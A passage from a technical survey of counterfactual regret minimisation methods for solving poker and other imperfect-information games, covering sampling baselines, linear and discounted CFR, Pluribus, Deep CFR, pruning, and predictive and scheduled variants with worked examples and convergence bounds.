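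Linear averaging had a separate problem: it helps when later strategies are much better than earlier ones, and Burch judged that sampled runs improve too slowly for that. Burch tried several repairs, including letting regrets fall to a floor below zero and weighting iterations in the average by √t or equally. At best, these made Monte Carlo CFR+ perform as well as plain Monte Carlo CFR. Burch suspected that no repair might exist, because CFR+ behaves much like accelerated optimisation methods, which accumulate errors when given inexact values.

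This diagnosis suggests a test. If noise is what makes clipping fail, clipping should work again once the noise is small enough.

### Baselines that reduce the noise

Schmid and colleagues reduced the noise with baselines, which are estimates of what each action is worth. In ordinary outcome sampling, an action that the program doesn't sample counts as worth zero, and the value of the sampled action is divided by its sampling probability. With a baseline, the program uses the estimate for every action and corrects it only for the sampled one. If b is the baseline, v the value found by sampling and q the probability of sampling the action, the new estimate is

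b + (v − b)/q for the sampled action, and b for the others.

This is correct on average even if the baseline is poor. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9 and the program samples each half the time. Without a baseline, it estimates their values as 20 and 0 or as 0 and 18, so the estimated difference is either +20 or −18. With a baseline of 9 for both actions, the estimates are 11 and 9 or 9 and 9, so the difference is either 2 or 0. The average difference is 1 in both cases, but the noise is far smaller with the baseline.

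Schmid and colleagues learned their baselines during the run from an average of earlier samples that gave recent ones more weight. They also used corrected estimates from later decisions to calculate the values of earlier ones, which reduced the variance at those earlier decisions too. In Leduc hold'em, the variance of the estimated values fell by three orders of magnitude. Baselines alone made Monte Carlo CFR about ten times as fast. With the CFR+ changes added, the method reached an exploitability in one million iterations that took plain Monte Carlo CFR 250 million.

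Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, improved the estimates further by keeping a separate baseline for every state. Schmid and colleagues had kept one baseline for each action at an information set, which groups states with very different values, such as holding a queen against a jack and holding a queen against a king. Using separate baselines reduced the variance by more than another order of magnitude in a version of sampling that draws the public actions at random but considers every possible private hand.

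Their best method, the predictive baseline, also calculates the values of the sampled actions under the next strategy. They proved that, with the same kind of sampling, the estimates have no noise once the program has sampled every ending of the game. The only randomness left is in which information sets the program updates.

Davis and colleagues used clipping and linear averaging throughout, and reported that both improved convergence with any baseline. Together with the earlier results, this is good evidence that noise caused much of the trouble with Monte Carlo CFR+, although both groups tested only Leduc hold'em and a variant of it. In that variant, player two pays player one 100 chips after every hand, regardless of the result. The payment doesn't change good strategy, but it makes zero a very poor estimate of every action's value, and any learned baseline did much better than no baseline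 in this game.

The baselines of Davis and colleagues have a drawback in very large games because they need memory proportional to the number of game states, which is usually much greater than the number of information sets. Linear CFR needs no additional memory.

### Linear CFR under sampling

Linear weighting handles noise better than clipping because multiplying noisy but unbiased regrets by fixed weights and adding them up gives an unbiased total. Clipping treats positive and negative errors differently, so errors that would cancel on average no longer cancel in the stored value. Linear weighting has a small drawback, which is that a weighted average of T equally noisy samples has a variance about a third higher than an ordinary average, because later samples get more weight.

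Brown and Sandholm tested linear weighting with external sampling. A sampled iteration changes only a few of the stored numbers, so discounting all of them after every iteration would take far longer than the iteration itself. They therefore discounted once every ten million nodes visited, multiplying all the regrets and the sums for the average strategy by n/(n + 1) at the end of the nth period. Iterations within a period have equal weight, and the nth period has weight proportional to n.

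The test games were the final betting rounds of two hands of no-limit hold'em, in situations from Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program that had beaten professional players in 2017. Players start a hand with $20,000. The pot started at $500 in one game and $3,750 in the other. Players could bet half the pot, the whole pot or everything they had left, and had fewer options for raises.

Linear weighting beat plain Monte Carlo CFR in both games when results were averaged over 100 runs. The advantage was greater with the $500 pot, where one bad bet can lose a player about forty times the pot. This fits the explanation from the million-point example, though two games can't establish a general rule. Brown and Sandholm later estimated the speed-up in such games at about threefold.

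### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) used linear weighting as one part of Pluribus, the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus computed a strategy for the whole game in advance, called the blueprint, by playing against itself for eight days on a 64-core server. During a match it used the blueprint mainly in the first betting round and searched for better strategies in the later ones.

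According to the supplement to Brown and Sandholm (2019), *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the program computed the blueprint with external sampling and used linear weighting only for the first 400 minutes, discounting its regrets and average strategy every ten minutes. After that, the benefit no longer justified the time that the multiplications took.

Stopping the discounting after 400 minutes made little difference, because the earliest iterations already had very little weight. The first ten minutes counted only about a fortieth as much as each ten-minute period after the discounting stopped. If the program did the same amount of work every minute, the first ten minutes made up about one part in 45,000 of the final regrets, compared with one part in 1,150 if all iterations had been weighted equally.

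Pluribus also limited how far regrets could fall, but its floor was −310,000,000 rather than zero. The floor kept the four-byte integers that stored the regrets from overflowing. It also helped with pruning, which saves time by skipping actions with very negative regrets. After the first 200 minutes, the program ignored most actions with a regret below −300,000,000 on 95 per cent of iterations. Because of the floor, a pruned action's regret had to rise by at most 10,000,000 before the program considered the action on every iteration again. Clipping regrets at zero would have made this kind of pruning impossible, because slightly bad and very bad actions would both have had a regret of zero.

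During play, Pluribus used linear CFR again for its searches, with sampling throughout. It played the final iteration's strategy instead of the weighted average, because the average still gave some probability to poor actions from earlier iterations. It used the average to estimate, from an outside observer's point of view, which cards each player, including Pluribus, might hold.

The match results are weak evidence of how much linear weighting contributed. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 25, but this reflects the whole system. Brown and Sandholm considered the limited search during play its most important innovation. They suspected that linear weighting had made the blueprint computation about three times as fast, but they based this estimate on two-player games because measuring the effect in Pluribus itself would have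 taken too much computation. The theory also doesn't cover six-player poker, where low regret doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

### Deep CFR

Brown and colleagues introduced Deep CFR in late 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019. It replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that estimates the regrets of an information set's actions from a description of the set. The network can therefore also estimate regrets for information sets that the program has never visited. This removes the need for a hand-made abstraction of the game.

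Each iteration starts with a number of walks with external sampling. The program stores each sampled instantaneous regret with its iteration number in a large memory. It then trains a network from scratch to predict all the regrets in the memory, multiplying the squared error on a sample from iteration t by t.

This is all that linear weighting requires, because the prediction that minimises a weighted squared error is the weighted average. If an action had a regret of 3 on iteration 1 and 0 on iteration 2, the best prediction is (1 × 3 + 2 × 0)/3 = 1. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) gives the general formula. The network approximates the regret from linear CFR, divided by the sum over all iterations of t times the opponent's and chance's reach probability. This sum is the same for every action at an information set, so dividing by it doesn't affect regret matching,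 and the division keeps the numbers within a range that a network can learn. A second network learns the average strategy the same way, also with weight t.

Clipping would be much harder to add. A network can learn a weighted average from a mixed collection of samples, but a clipped value depends on the order in which gains and losses arrived. Brown and colleagues chose linear CFR because it tolerates approximation errors well, unlike most of the faster variants of CFR.

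The Deep CFR experiments tested linear weighting in flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has more than a billion information sets. Without linear weighting, Deep CFR reached a similar exploitability but took longer. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also credits linear weighting with better performance. Other design choices had a larger effect on final exploitability. Continuing to train the old network instead of starting from scratch raised it by about half, as did playing uniformly, rather than choosing the action with the highest regret, when no action had positive regret.

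Brown and colleagues proved a bound for Deep CFR with equal weights, but gave none for linear weights because nobody had shown a convergence rate for linear CFR with sampling.

Experiments with the memory show that discarding old samples can also do harm. Once the memory was full, the standard version kept a random selection of samples from all iterations. When the program instead kept only the most recent samples, exploitability stopped falling and began to rise as soon as the memory filled up, even though the memory held samples from many iterations. The general bound for weighted regret gives a likely reason. If only a fixed number of recent iterations count, the bound stops falling, as it does with a constant discount factor.

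## Discounted CFR in 2018: separate discounts for positive regrets, negative regrets and the average

Linear CFR discounts everything it stores at the same rate. Clipping can also be seen as a discount, which multiplies negative regrets by 0 and positive regrets by 1. LCFR+, which combined linear discounting with clipping, did badly, and Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* presents discounted CFR as a less aggressive way to combine them. Discounted CFR, which comes from the same 2018 paper as linear CFR, has separate discounts for positive regrets, negative regrets and the average strategy. CFR, CFR+ and linear CFR are all special cases of it.

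### The family and its three parameters

The parameters are called α, β and γ. Each iteration updates the stored regrets R and the strategy sums S as in CFR, and then shrinks them:

```
ITERATION t
  update R and S as in CFR
  for every entry of R:
      if it is positive, multiply it by t^α / (t^α + 1)
      if it is negative, multiply it by t^β / (t^β + 1)
  multiply every entry of S by (t / (t + 1))^γ
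```

As with clipping, the program must add up the contributions of all the states in an information set before it checks the sign. A larger α or β discounts regrets less, because the factor is closer to 1, but a larger γ makes old strategies fade faster.

These are the settings for the methods covered so far, with the factors that each applies on iteration 10:

| Method | α | β | γ | Positive regrets | Negative regrets | Average |
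|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+, linear average | ∞ | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| CFR+, quadratic average | ∞ | −∞ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Discounted CFR, default | 3/2 | 0 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The infinite settings match CFR and CFR+ only if ∞ is defined as a factor of 1 and −∞ as a factor of 0 on every iteration, including the first. Every power of 1 is 1, so on iteration 1 the formula gives a factor of 1/2 whatever the exponent. Without this convention, α = ∞ would halve the first positive regrets, and β = −∞ would halve the first negative regrets instead of removing them.

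Brown and Sandholm chose the default of 3/2, 0 and 2 by experiment. The best values differed from game to game in their preliminary tests, but this combination was consistently stronger than CFR+. "Discounted CFR" without further details usually means these settings.

### One action under four methods

Suppose an action has instantaneous regrets of +2, −6, +1 and +4 on four successive iterations. The table gives its stored value just after each regret is added. *Dynamic Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this order, discounting the old value and then adding the new regret, which is equivalent to discounting at the end of the previous iteration.

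| Regret | CFR | CFR+ | Linear CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −6 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 − 6, clipped to 0 | 1/2 × 2 − 6 = −5 | 1/2 × 2 − 6 = −5 |
| +1 | −4 + 1 = −3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2/3 × (−5) + 1 = −2.33 | 1/2 × (−5) + 1 = −1.5 |
| +4 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3/4 × (−2.33) + 4 = 2.25 | 1/2 × (−1.5) + 4 = 3.25 |

CFR+ discards the loss of 6 immediately and would play the action on iteration 4. The other three methods would first play it on iteration 5. By then, the loss counts least in discounted CFR, more in linear CFR and most in CFR. In a real run, the regrets would depend on the strategies played, so the four methods would not receive the same regrets. The final values also matter only relative to those of the other actions, which each method discounts differently.

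The average strategy after these four iterations weights them as follows, leaving aside the player's own reach probability:

| Averaging | γ | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Linear | 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1/30 | 4/30 | 9/30 | 16/30 |

The last row follows from multiplying the discounts together. The factors (t/(t + 1))² between iteration s and iteration T multiply to (s/T)², so iteration s has weight proportional to s².

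### Positive regrets: a discount that wears off

With α = 1, as in linear CFR, the weight of any given iteration shrinks towards zero as the run continues. With α = 3/2, the discount factors approach 1 so quickly that their product over all iterations converges to about 0.11. A positive regret from iteration 1 therefore permanently keeps about 11 per cent of its original size, provided that the stored value stays positive. One from iteration 10 keeps about 52 per cent, and one from iteration 100 about 82 per cent. In general, old positive regrets fade to zero unless α is greater than 1.

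This makes the default much slower than linear CFR to recover from the million-point mistake. Brown and Sandholm give no figure for the default, but extending the earlier calculation gives roughly 52,000 iterations, compared with 970 for linear CFR. The default shrinks the regrets from the first iteration to about a ninth of their size, so it recovers about nine times as fast as CFR+. But its recovery time still grows in proportion to the size of the mistake, whereas in linear CFR it grows with the square root.

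The gap is smaller for smaller mistakes. If the worst action loses 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, the same calculation gives about 470 iterations for CFR+, 77 for the default and 30 for linear CFR. Linear CFR still needs the fewest iterations after a single early mistake, so any argument for the default has to be based on its performance in whole games.

### Negative regrets: halving instead of clipping

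With β = 0, the factor for negative regrets is always 1/2, because t⁰ is 1 on every iteration. This limits how far a stored value can fall. Let Δ be the range of payoffs in the game, so that no instantaneous regret is below −Δ. Even if an action's instantaneous regret is −Δ on every iteration, its stored value after n iterations is −Δ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹), which is always above −2Δ.

An action that keeps losing 1 per iteration settles at a stored value of −2. If it then starts to gain 1 per iteration, the value rises to 0 after one iteration and to 1 after two, so the action is available again almost as soon as under clipping. In Burch's example, where the better action changes from left to right halfway through, the default earns a total of 94.9, close to RM+'s 96.3.

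Halving differs from clipping when an action loses a lot and then gains a little, as in the four-step example, where it loses 6 and then gains 1. Clipping leaves a positive value, so the player tries the action again at once, whereas halving leaves −1.5, so the player avoids the action until it gains more.

### Room for pruning

Preventing regrets from falling far below zero has a drawback, because some programs save time by skipping actions whose regrets are that low. Brown and Sandholm (2016) explain how this works in CFR in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*. The simplest form, partial pruning, skips the parts of the tree that the opponent currently never reaches, since they contribute nothing to the player's regrets. This alone saves a factor of 30 in some games.

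Regret-based pruning also skips the player's own unused actions. If an action has a regret of −100 and can gain at most 2 per iteration, the player cannot start using it for at least 50 iterations, so the program can ignore everything below it until then. Afterwards the program makes up the missed iterations in a single pass through the branch, in which the player responds to the average of the strategies the opponent used while the branch was skipped. This works because the player never entered the branch during those iterations, so its choices there could not have affected anyone else's regrets.

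A later version, which Brown and Sandholm call total regret-based pruning, also deletes the numbers stored for a skipped branch. In their experiments, it cut memory use by a factor of ten, and by more in larger games. They proved that certain poor actions need only about ln T visits in T iterations.

How long a program can skip an action depends on how negative its stored value can become. The following calculation takes an action that has lost 1 on each of 10,000 iterations and can gain at most 1 per iteration from then on:

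| Method | Stored value | Gains of 1 needed to bring it above zero |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | −10,000 | 10,001 |
| Linear CFR | −5,000 | about 4,100 |
| Discounted CFR with β = 1/2 | −100 | about 70 |
| Discounted CFR with β = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| CFR+ | 0 | 1 |

With the default, a program can skip almost nothing, so Brown and Sandholm also tested β = 1/2, which multiplies negative regrets by √t/(√t + 1). Under this setting the regret of a consistently bad action falls without limit, though only in proportion to √t. However, the algorithm responds more slowly when an action improves. In Burch's example, right comes back into use about six iterations after the change instead of two or three. A program that prunes with discounted regrets must also allow for the discount, which moves a negative regret towards zero even while the program ignores the action.

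### Quadratic averaging

Brown and Sandholm found that CFR+ converges faster when the average strategy weights iteration t by t² instead of t. They used quadratic weights for CFR+ and its variants throughout their experiments, so the CFR+ in their comparisons is stronger than the 2015 version.

After 100 iterations, the last fifty make up about 87 per cent of a quadratic average, compared with three quarters of a linear one. The first iteration makes up one part in 338,350 of the quadratic average. The discount on the average soon becomes mild, however. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm note in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* that with γ = 2 the discount factor reaches 0.9 within 19 iterations, and they based later schedules on the idea that this is too soon.

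The theory does not favour steeper weights. Brown and Sandholm proved a bound for CFR+ with any weights w₁ to w_T that never decrease. The proof for linear averaging carries over: since no stored value is negative, the weighted regret of an action is at most w_T times its final stored value. The exploitability of the average, summed over the players, is then at most

Δ(|I₁| + |I₂|)√|A| × √T × w_T / (w₁ + … + w_T),

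with |I₁|, |I₂| and |A| as in the earlier bound for CFR+. With equal weights this is the bound for CFR. With weights t^γ it is about γ + 1 times as large, so linear averaging doubles it and quadratic averaging triples it. Going by the bound alone, a quadratic average may need nine times as many iterations as an equal one for the same guarantee.

If all the weight goes to the last iteration, the bound grows with √T and guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the lack of any guarantee for the current strategy. The proof doesn't show that strategies improve during a run, so the bound must also hold when the last iterations are the worst. In practice, strategies usually do improve, and steeper weights then help.

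### Why the default settings converge

The default discounts positive regrets, negative regrets and the average at three different rates, so the standard link between regret and equilibrium does not apply directly. The regret has to be small under the weights used in the average, and an extension of the argument for CFR+ shows why it is.

Let Qₜ be the stored value of an action just after the regret from iteration t is added, fₜ the factor that then multiplies Qₜ, and uₜ the weight of iteration t in the average strategy.

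1. Each new stored value is the discounted old one plus the new regret, so rₜ = Qₜ − fₜ₋₁Qₜ₋₁.
2. Multiplying by uₜ, adding up and collecting the terms for each Q shows that the weighted regret is u_T Q_T plus the sum of (uₜ − fₜuₜ₊₁)Qₜ over all earlier iterations.
3. No term in that sum is positive as long as fₜ is at least uₜ/uₜ₊₁ when Qₜ is positive and at most uₜ/uₜ₊₁ when Qₜ is negative.
4. The weighted regret is then at most u_T Q_T. Discounting only shrinks the positive stored values, so the usual potential argument still gives Q_T ≤ Δ√(|A|T).

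The ratio uₜ/uₜ₊₁ in step 3 is (t/(t + 1))^γ, the factor by which the program discounts the average. The condition therefore requires this factor to be at least the factor for negative regrets and at most the factor for positive ones. The default settings meet it on iteration 10, with factors of 0.50 for negative regrets, 0.83 for the average and 0.97 for positive regrets. CFR+ multiplies negative regrets by 0 and positive regrets by 1, so any non-decreasing averaging weights meet the condition. Linear CFR meets it because all three factors are equal. CFR with a linear average does not, because it keeps negative regrets in full but discounts the average.

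With the default parameters, the condition fails only for negative values on the first two iterations, where the factor of 1/2 is larger than 1/4 and 4/9. These two terms add at most 1.75Δ to a sum that is then divided by the total weight, about T³/3, so their effect soon becomes negligible.

Brown and Sandholm took a somewhat different route. They used a lemma about any sequence whose running total never falls below some limit C and ends at no more than B. Reweighting such a sequence with non-decreasing weights gives a total of at most w_T(B − C). The halving of negative regrets provides the limit C = −2Δ. Their theorem bounds the exploitability of the default's average strategy by

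6Δ(|I₁| + |I₂|)(√|A| + 1/√T) / √T.

For long runs, this bound is six times the bound for CFR, so the same guarantee would take 36 times as many iterations. The four steps above give half that constant, the same as for CFR+ with a quadratic average. With either constant the rate is 1/√T, and the proof gives no reason to expect the default to be faster than CFR.

The theorem covers only α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2. A second theorem covers α = 3/2, β = 1/2 and γ = 2, with a constant of 9. With β = 1/2, negative regrets have no fixed lower bound, but Brown and Sandholm showed by induction that they never fall below −Δ√T after discounting. If the value is at least −Δ√T after iteration T, it is at least −Δ(√T + 1) after the next regret is added. Multiplying by the discount √(T + 1)/(√(T + 1) + 1) then raises it to at least −Δ√(T + 1). Negative regrets of this size are harmless because positive regrets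 may grow at the same rate.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to all values of α from 1 to 5, β from −5 to 0 and γ from 0 to any fixed limit U, with a bound that grows in proportion to U + 1. Because this theorem doesn't cover β above 0, the version suited to pruning still depends on the separate proof from 2018. All these proofs assume simultaneous updates, but the guarantees also hold for the alternating updates used in practice, because the improvement term for those updates is still non-negative under discounting.

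### Four poker endgames and Goofspiel

Brown and Sandholm tested the unsampled algorithms on four subgames of two-player no-limit hold'em and on a small version of the card game Goofspiel. Subgames 3 and 4 are the two from the sampled tests, and all four use the same starting money and bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm selected them before running any tests:

| Subgame | Starts at | Pot | Most a player can still lose, relative to the pot |
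|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third betting round | $500 | 40 times |
| 2 | third betting round | $4,780 | 3.7 times |
| 3 | final betting round | $500 | 40 times |
| 4 | final betting round | $3,750 | 4.8 times |

Subgame 1 is the most common situation at that point in a hand and the hardest to solve, because its remaining tree is the largest.

In Goofspiel, each player bid for prizes with five cards worth 1 to 5. The prizes, also worth 1 to 5, appeared in ascending order. In each round both players secretly chose a card. The higher card won the prize, and players who chose equal cards split it. The payoff was the difference between the players' prize totals, so no single choice could lose as much as calling a bet of forty times the pot in poker.

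All algorithms updated the players in turn. They ran for 32,768 iterations in the poker subgames and 8,192 in Goofspiel. Brown and Sandholm considered the range from 100 to 1,000 iterations arguably the most important, because poker programs usually stop there.

Linear CFR had the most uneven results. In subgames 1 and 3, where the pot is small and mistakes are expensive, it did far better than CFR+ over the number of iterations that a program would normally run. It appeared to fall behind CFR+ in the long run, and it did poorly in Goofspiel. The pattern supports the explanation that linear weighting helps the algorithm recover from large mistakes. Linear CFR's later weakness shows that a steady discount is a disadvantage once the large mistakes are over, though Brown and Sandholm did not say what causes it.

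The default settings were more reliable. They matched or beat CFR+ in all five games, usually by a factor of two or three in the poker subgames, and performed practically identically to it in Goofspiel. The abstract's claim that a variant outperforms CFR+ "in every game tested" is therefore slightly overstated.

The variant with α = 3/2, β = −∞ and γ = 2 differs from the CFR+ baseline only in discounting positive regrets. Both clip negative regrets and average quadratically. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent (2024)* calls this kind of algorithm DCFR+. Brown and Sandholm found that the variant generally did as well as the default, so most of the improvement over CFR+ seems to come from discounting positive regrets.

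With full clipping, exploitability spiked in rare cases, such as subgame 2, and took many iterations to come down again, so Brown and Sandholm recommended halving negative regrets instead. They did not explain the spikes, but a plausible cause is that clipping lets a very bad action return after a single good iteration, as in the four-step example. Discounting the other actions' positive regrets would make this worse by giving the returning action a larger share of the probability.

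With β = 1/2 instead of 0, performance was very similar in the poker subgames but noticeably worse in Goofspiel. Brown and Sandholm suggested β = 1/2 for games that have large mistakes and allow pruning, and the default otherwise. Their experiments counted iterations and did not include pruning, so they do not measure how much time pruning would save.

Five games are a narrow basis for choosing three parameters, especially since four of them are endgames of the same poker variant. The tests support the default as a safe replacement for CFR+ in poker, but they are weak evidence that 3/2, 0 and 2 are the best values for other games.

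### NormalHedge and counting the last iteration twice

Brown and Sandholm also tried changing how the player turns regrets into a strategy. NormalHedge, a rule that Kamalika Chaudhuri, Yoav Freund and Daniel Hsu published in 2009, has no parameters to tune and ignores negative regrets, as regret matching does. It favours the leading actions more strongly, giving each action a probability proportional to

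R⁺ × exp((R⁺)² / 2c),

where R⁺ is the positive part of the action's regret. The rule chooses the number c so that the exponential factor averages e, about 2.72, over all the actions. With regrets of 2 and 1, regret matching plays the first action 67 per cent of the time and NormalHedge 85 per cent.

With the default discounts, NormalHedge needed fewer iterations than regret matching in subgames 1 and 3 and more in subgames 2 and 4. With linear CFR, it did worse in all four. Finding c requires a numerical search at every information set, which made each iteration take five times as long in Brown and Sandholm's program. NormalHedge was therefore slower overall, even where it needed fewer iterations. It might still be worthwhile in a program limited mainly by the speed of memory access.

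The other change was optimism, a simple form of prediction that counts the latest instantaneous regret twice when choosing the next strategy but only once in the stored total. It made the default, the best discounting scheme of 2018, worse in every poker subgame. It improved linear CFR in subgames 1 and 3 and made it worse in the other two.

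## Changing the discount after 2019: predictions, schedules and rules found by machine

Brown and Sandholm tried adding optimism to discounted CFR on poker in 2018, but it did not help. Two years later, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm combined a similar idea with clipping and tested it mostly on games other than poker. In those games it beat every earlier method, sometimes by many orders of magnitude. They also found that the default settings of discounted CFR work much less well outside poker.

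### Predictive CFR+

Their paper, *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, introduced predictive CFR+. It stores regrets exactly as CFR+ does, but adds a forecast m of the next regret before choosing a strategy:

```
stored value:       Q(t) = max(Q(t−1) + r(t), 0)
next strategy:      proportional to max(Q(t) + m(t+1), 0)
weight in average:  t²
```

At a player's last decision in a game, the forecast is the latest regret. Suppose two actions have stored values of 4 and 2, and their latest regrets were −1 and +1. CFR+ would play the first action two thirds of the time. Predictive CFR+ adds the latest regrets to the stored values to get 3 and 3, so it plays each action half the time, but it keeps 4 and 2 as the stored values. At earlier decisions, the forecast is based on the opponent repeating their last strategy and the player using their own new strategies further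 down the tree. The 2018 version of optimism did not include the player's new strategies in its forecast.

The rule comes from a connection with online mirror descent, a standard learning method that moves towards whatever did well on the last step and pays a penalty for moving far. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm proved that RM+ is mirror descent applied to the list of stored values, which may not go below zero. Clipping is the step that enforces this limit. Mirror descent already had a predictive version with a known guarantee, which they carried over:

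1. Let E be the sum, over all iterations, of the squared distance between the forecast regrets and the actual ones. For any step size η, the player's regret is at most 1/(2η) + ηE.
2. The step size multiplies all the stored values by the same number, which leaves the strategy unchanged. The bound therefore holds for every η at once.
3. The best choice of η gives a regret of at most √(2E).

Accurate forecasts keep E small, which keeps the regret small. If the forecasts are poor, E grows in proportion to T and the usual √T bound applies.

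Farina, Kroer and Sandholm compared the method with CFR+, linear CFR and the default discounted CFR on 18 games, with alternating updates throughout. Besides card and dice games, they used small versions of Battleship and a pursuit game in which two patrols try to catch an attacker crossing a graph. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten in exploitability:

| Game | Predictive CFR+ against the other methods |
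|---|---|
| Battleship, pursuit | 3 to 6 orders of magnitude better after 500 iterations, about 10 after 2,000 |
| Goofspiel, five cards | half an order to one order better |
| Liar's dice | about equal to discounted CFR |
| Leduc hold'em | slightly better than CFR+, worse than discounted CFR |
| Endgame from Libratus | about equal to CFR+, worse than discounted CFR |

Outside poker, discounted CFR usually did worse than CFR+ and never did better. Quadratic averaging made CFR+ worse in every game except poker and liar's dice. In Leduc hold'em and the endgame, CFR+ with quadratic averaging did slightly better than predictive CFR+, so the predictions gave no advantage in those two games once both methods used the same average.

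Farina, Kroer and Sandholm linked the differences to the accuracy of the forecasts. The average error was around 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel but 10⁻³ in the endgame, and in Battleship it soon became tiny. This explanation is partly circular, because last iteration's regret is a good forecast when the strategies have almost stopped changing, and that also happens when a method has nearly converged for some other reason.

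### Joining prediction to discounting

Predictive CFR+ keeps every positive regret at full weight, so one expensive mistake can slow it down just as it slows CFR+. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* demonstrates this with a small game, in which player one receives these amounts from player two:

| | Two plays 1 | Two plays 2 | Two plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
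| One plays 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| One plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Player two's third action is never better than the first, and once player two stops using it, player one's third action is useless too. In equilibrium, both players choose their first action two thirds of the time and their second action otherwise. Predictive CFR+ solves the game very quickly without the third actions. When they are included, player one soon switches to their third action, and player two's stored values after the first iteration are 33.3, 33.3 and 0. The first two values must reach a ratio of 2 to 1, which takes about 1,500 iterations because later regrets are small.

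PDCFR+ reaches the same ratio in about 200 iterations by discounting the stored values:

```
discount:           d(t) = t^α / (t^α + 1)
stored value:       Q(t) = max(d(t−1) × Q(t−1) + r(t), 0)
next strategy:      proportional to max(d(t) × Q(t) + r(t), 0)
weight in average:  t^γ
```

The recommended settings are α = 2.3 and γ = 5. Without the forecast, the method is DCFR+. An evolutionary search had already found one version of DCFR+ in 2022, with α = 1.5 and γ = 4.

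Both methods follow from mirror descent with weighted regrets. If iteration t has weight w(t), the update uses w(t) × r(t) in place of r(t), and the stored value becomes max(Q(t−1) + w(t) × r(t), 0). Dividing each stored value by its iteration's weight leaves the strategy unchanged and turns the weights into a discount of w(t−1)/w(t) on the previous value. The weight has the same effect as a step size that grows during the run, so the large regrets of the first iterations cannot dominate the stored values for long.

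The paper's convergence theorem requires the regret weights to grow at least as fast as the averaging weights. The recommended settings don't meet this condition. With α = 2.3, the regret weight never rises above about three times its initial value, while the averaging weight grows as t⁵. The paper acknowledges going beyond the theorem because a wider range of values worked well. For DCFR+, the earlier argument for discounted CFR's default settings covers what the theorem does not, because clipping leaves no negative values and the average discounts old iterations faster than the stored regrets do.

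The tests covered twelve games and 20,000 iterations. In Goofspiel, Battleship and liar's dice, PDCFR+ beat the other methods by four to eight orders of magnitude. It also did best in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc hold'em it trailed CFR+ and discounted CFR for the first 10,000 iterations. In two hold'em endgames, DCFR+ was the fastest and PDCFR+ was no better than CFR+.

Much of PDCFR+'s gain came from how it weights the average strategy. Predictive CFR+ improved in nine of the twelve games when it also used γ = 5, and it matched PDCFR+ in six. PDCFR+ was still clearly faster in five, by five to seven orders of magnitude in the larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, so discounting the regrets helped as well. The comparison with discounted CFR favours PDCFR+, because PDCFR+ used values of α and γ tuned with a coarse grid search, whereas discounted CFR ran with its 2018 defaults.

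A rough calculation suggests why a steeper average can matter so much. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the first ten strategies make up about one part in a million of a quadratic average. If they lose around a chip each, exploitability can hardly fall far below a millionth of a chip, however good the later strategies are. With γ = 5, their share is about one part in a trillion. Gains this large are possible only if the current strategies become very accurate. With prediction, they seem to do so in many small games, but much less in poker.

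### Exponents that change during the run

The methods so far keep their exponents fixed. Dynamic discounted CFR, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps discounted CFR's update rule but lets a learned policy change α, β and γ during the run, within the range −5 to 5. They trained the policy, a neural network, on four small games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. In each new game, the program calculates features of the run and feeds them to the network, which returns the exponents.

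According to Zhang and colleagues, the training took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, and the program needs extra processes to calculate the features without slowing the run. They asked whether a fixed formula could do as well. In the version they first released in 2024 and later revised for a 2026 conference, each exponent follows a straight line, where n is the planned number of iterations:

```
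α = 1 + 3t/n
β = −1 − 2t/n
γ = 30 − 5t/n   or   15 − 5t/n
```

Discounted CFR with these *hyperparameter schedules* is called HS-DCFR(30) or HS-DCFR(15), depending on the starting value of γ. HS-PCFR+ is predictive CFR+ with only the schedule for γ. The changes take fewer than fifteen lines of code, but they require the length of the run to be fixed in advance.

Under the schedules for α and β, the rule at first multiplies positive regrets by t/(t + 1), as in linear CFR, and from about iteration 10 it removes more than nine tenths of any negative regret on each iteration. This is close to LCFR+, which did badly when Brown and Sandholm used it for whole runs. A third of the way through a run of 1,000 iterations, the rule barely discounts positive regrets, and the method is almost CFR+. By the end, a positive regret from the first iteration has kept about 2 per cent of its size, compared with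 11 per cent or more under the default settings of discounted CFR.

The schedule for γ is a much bigger change. These are the numbers of final iterations that hold half the weight of the average in a run of 1,000:

| Averaging | Final iterations holding half the weight |
|---|---|
| Linear, t | 293 |
| Quadratic, t² | 206 |
| PDCFR+, t⁵ | 109 |
| Schedule starting at 15 | about 60 |
| Schedule starting at 30 | about 27 |

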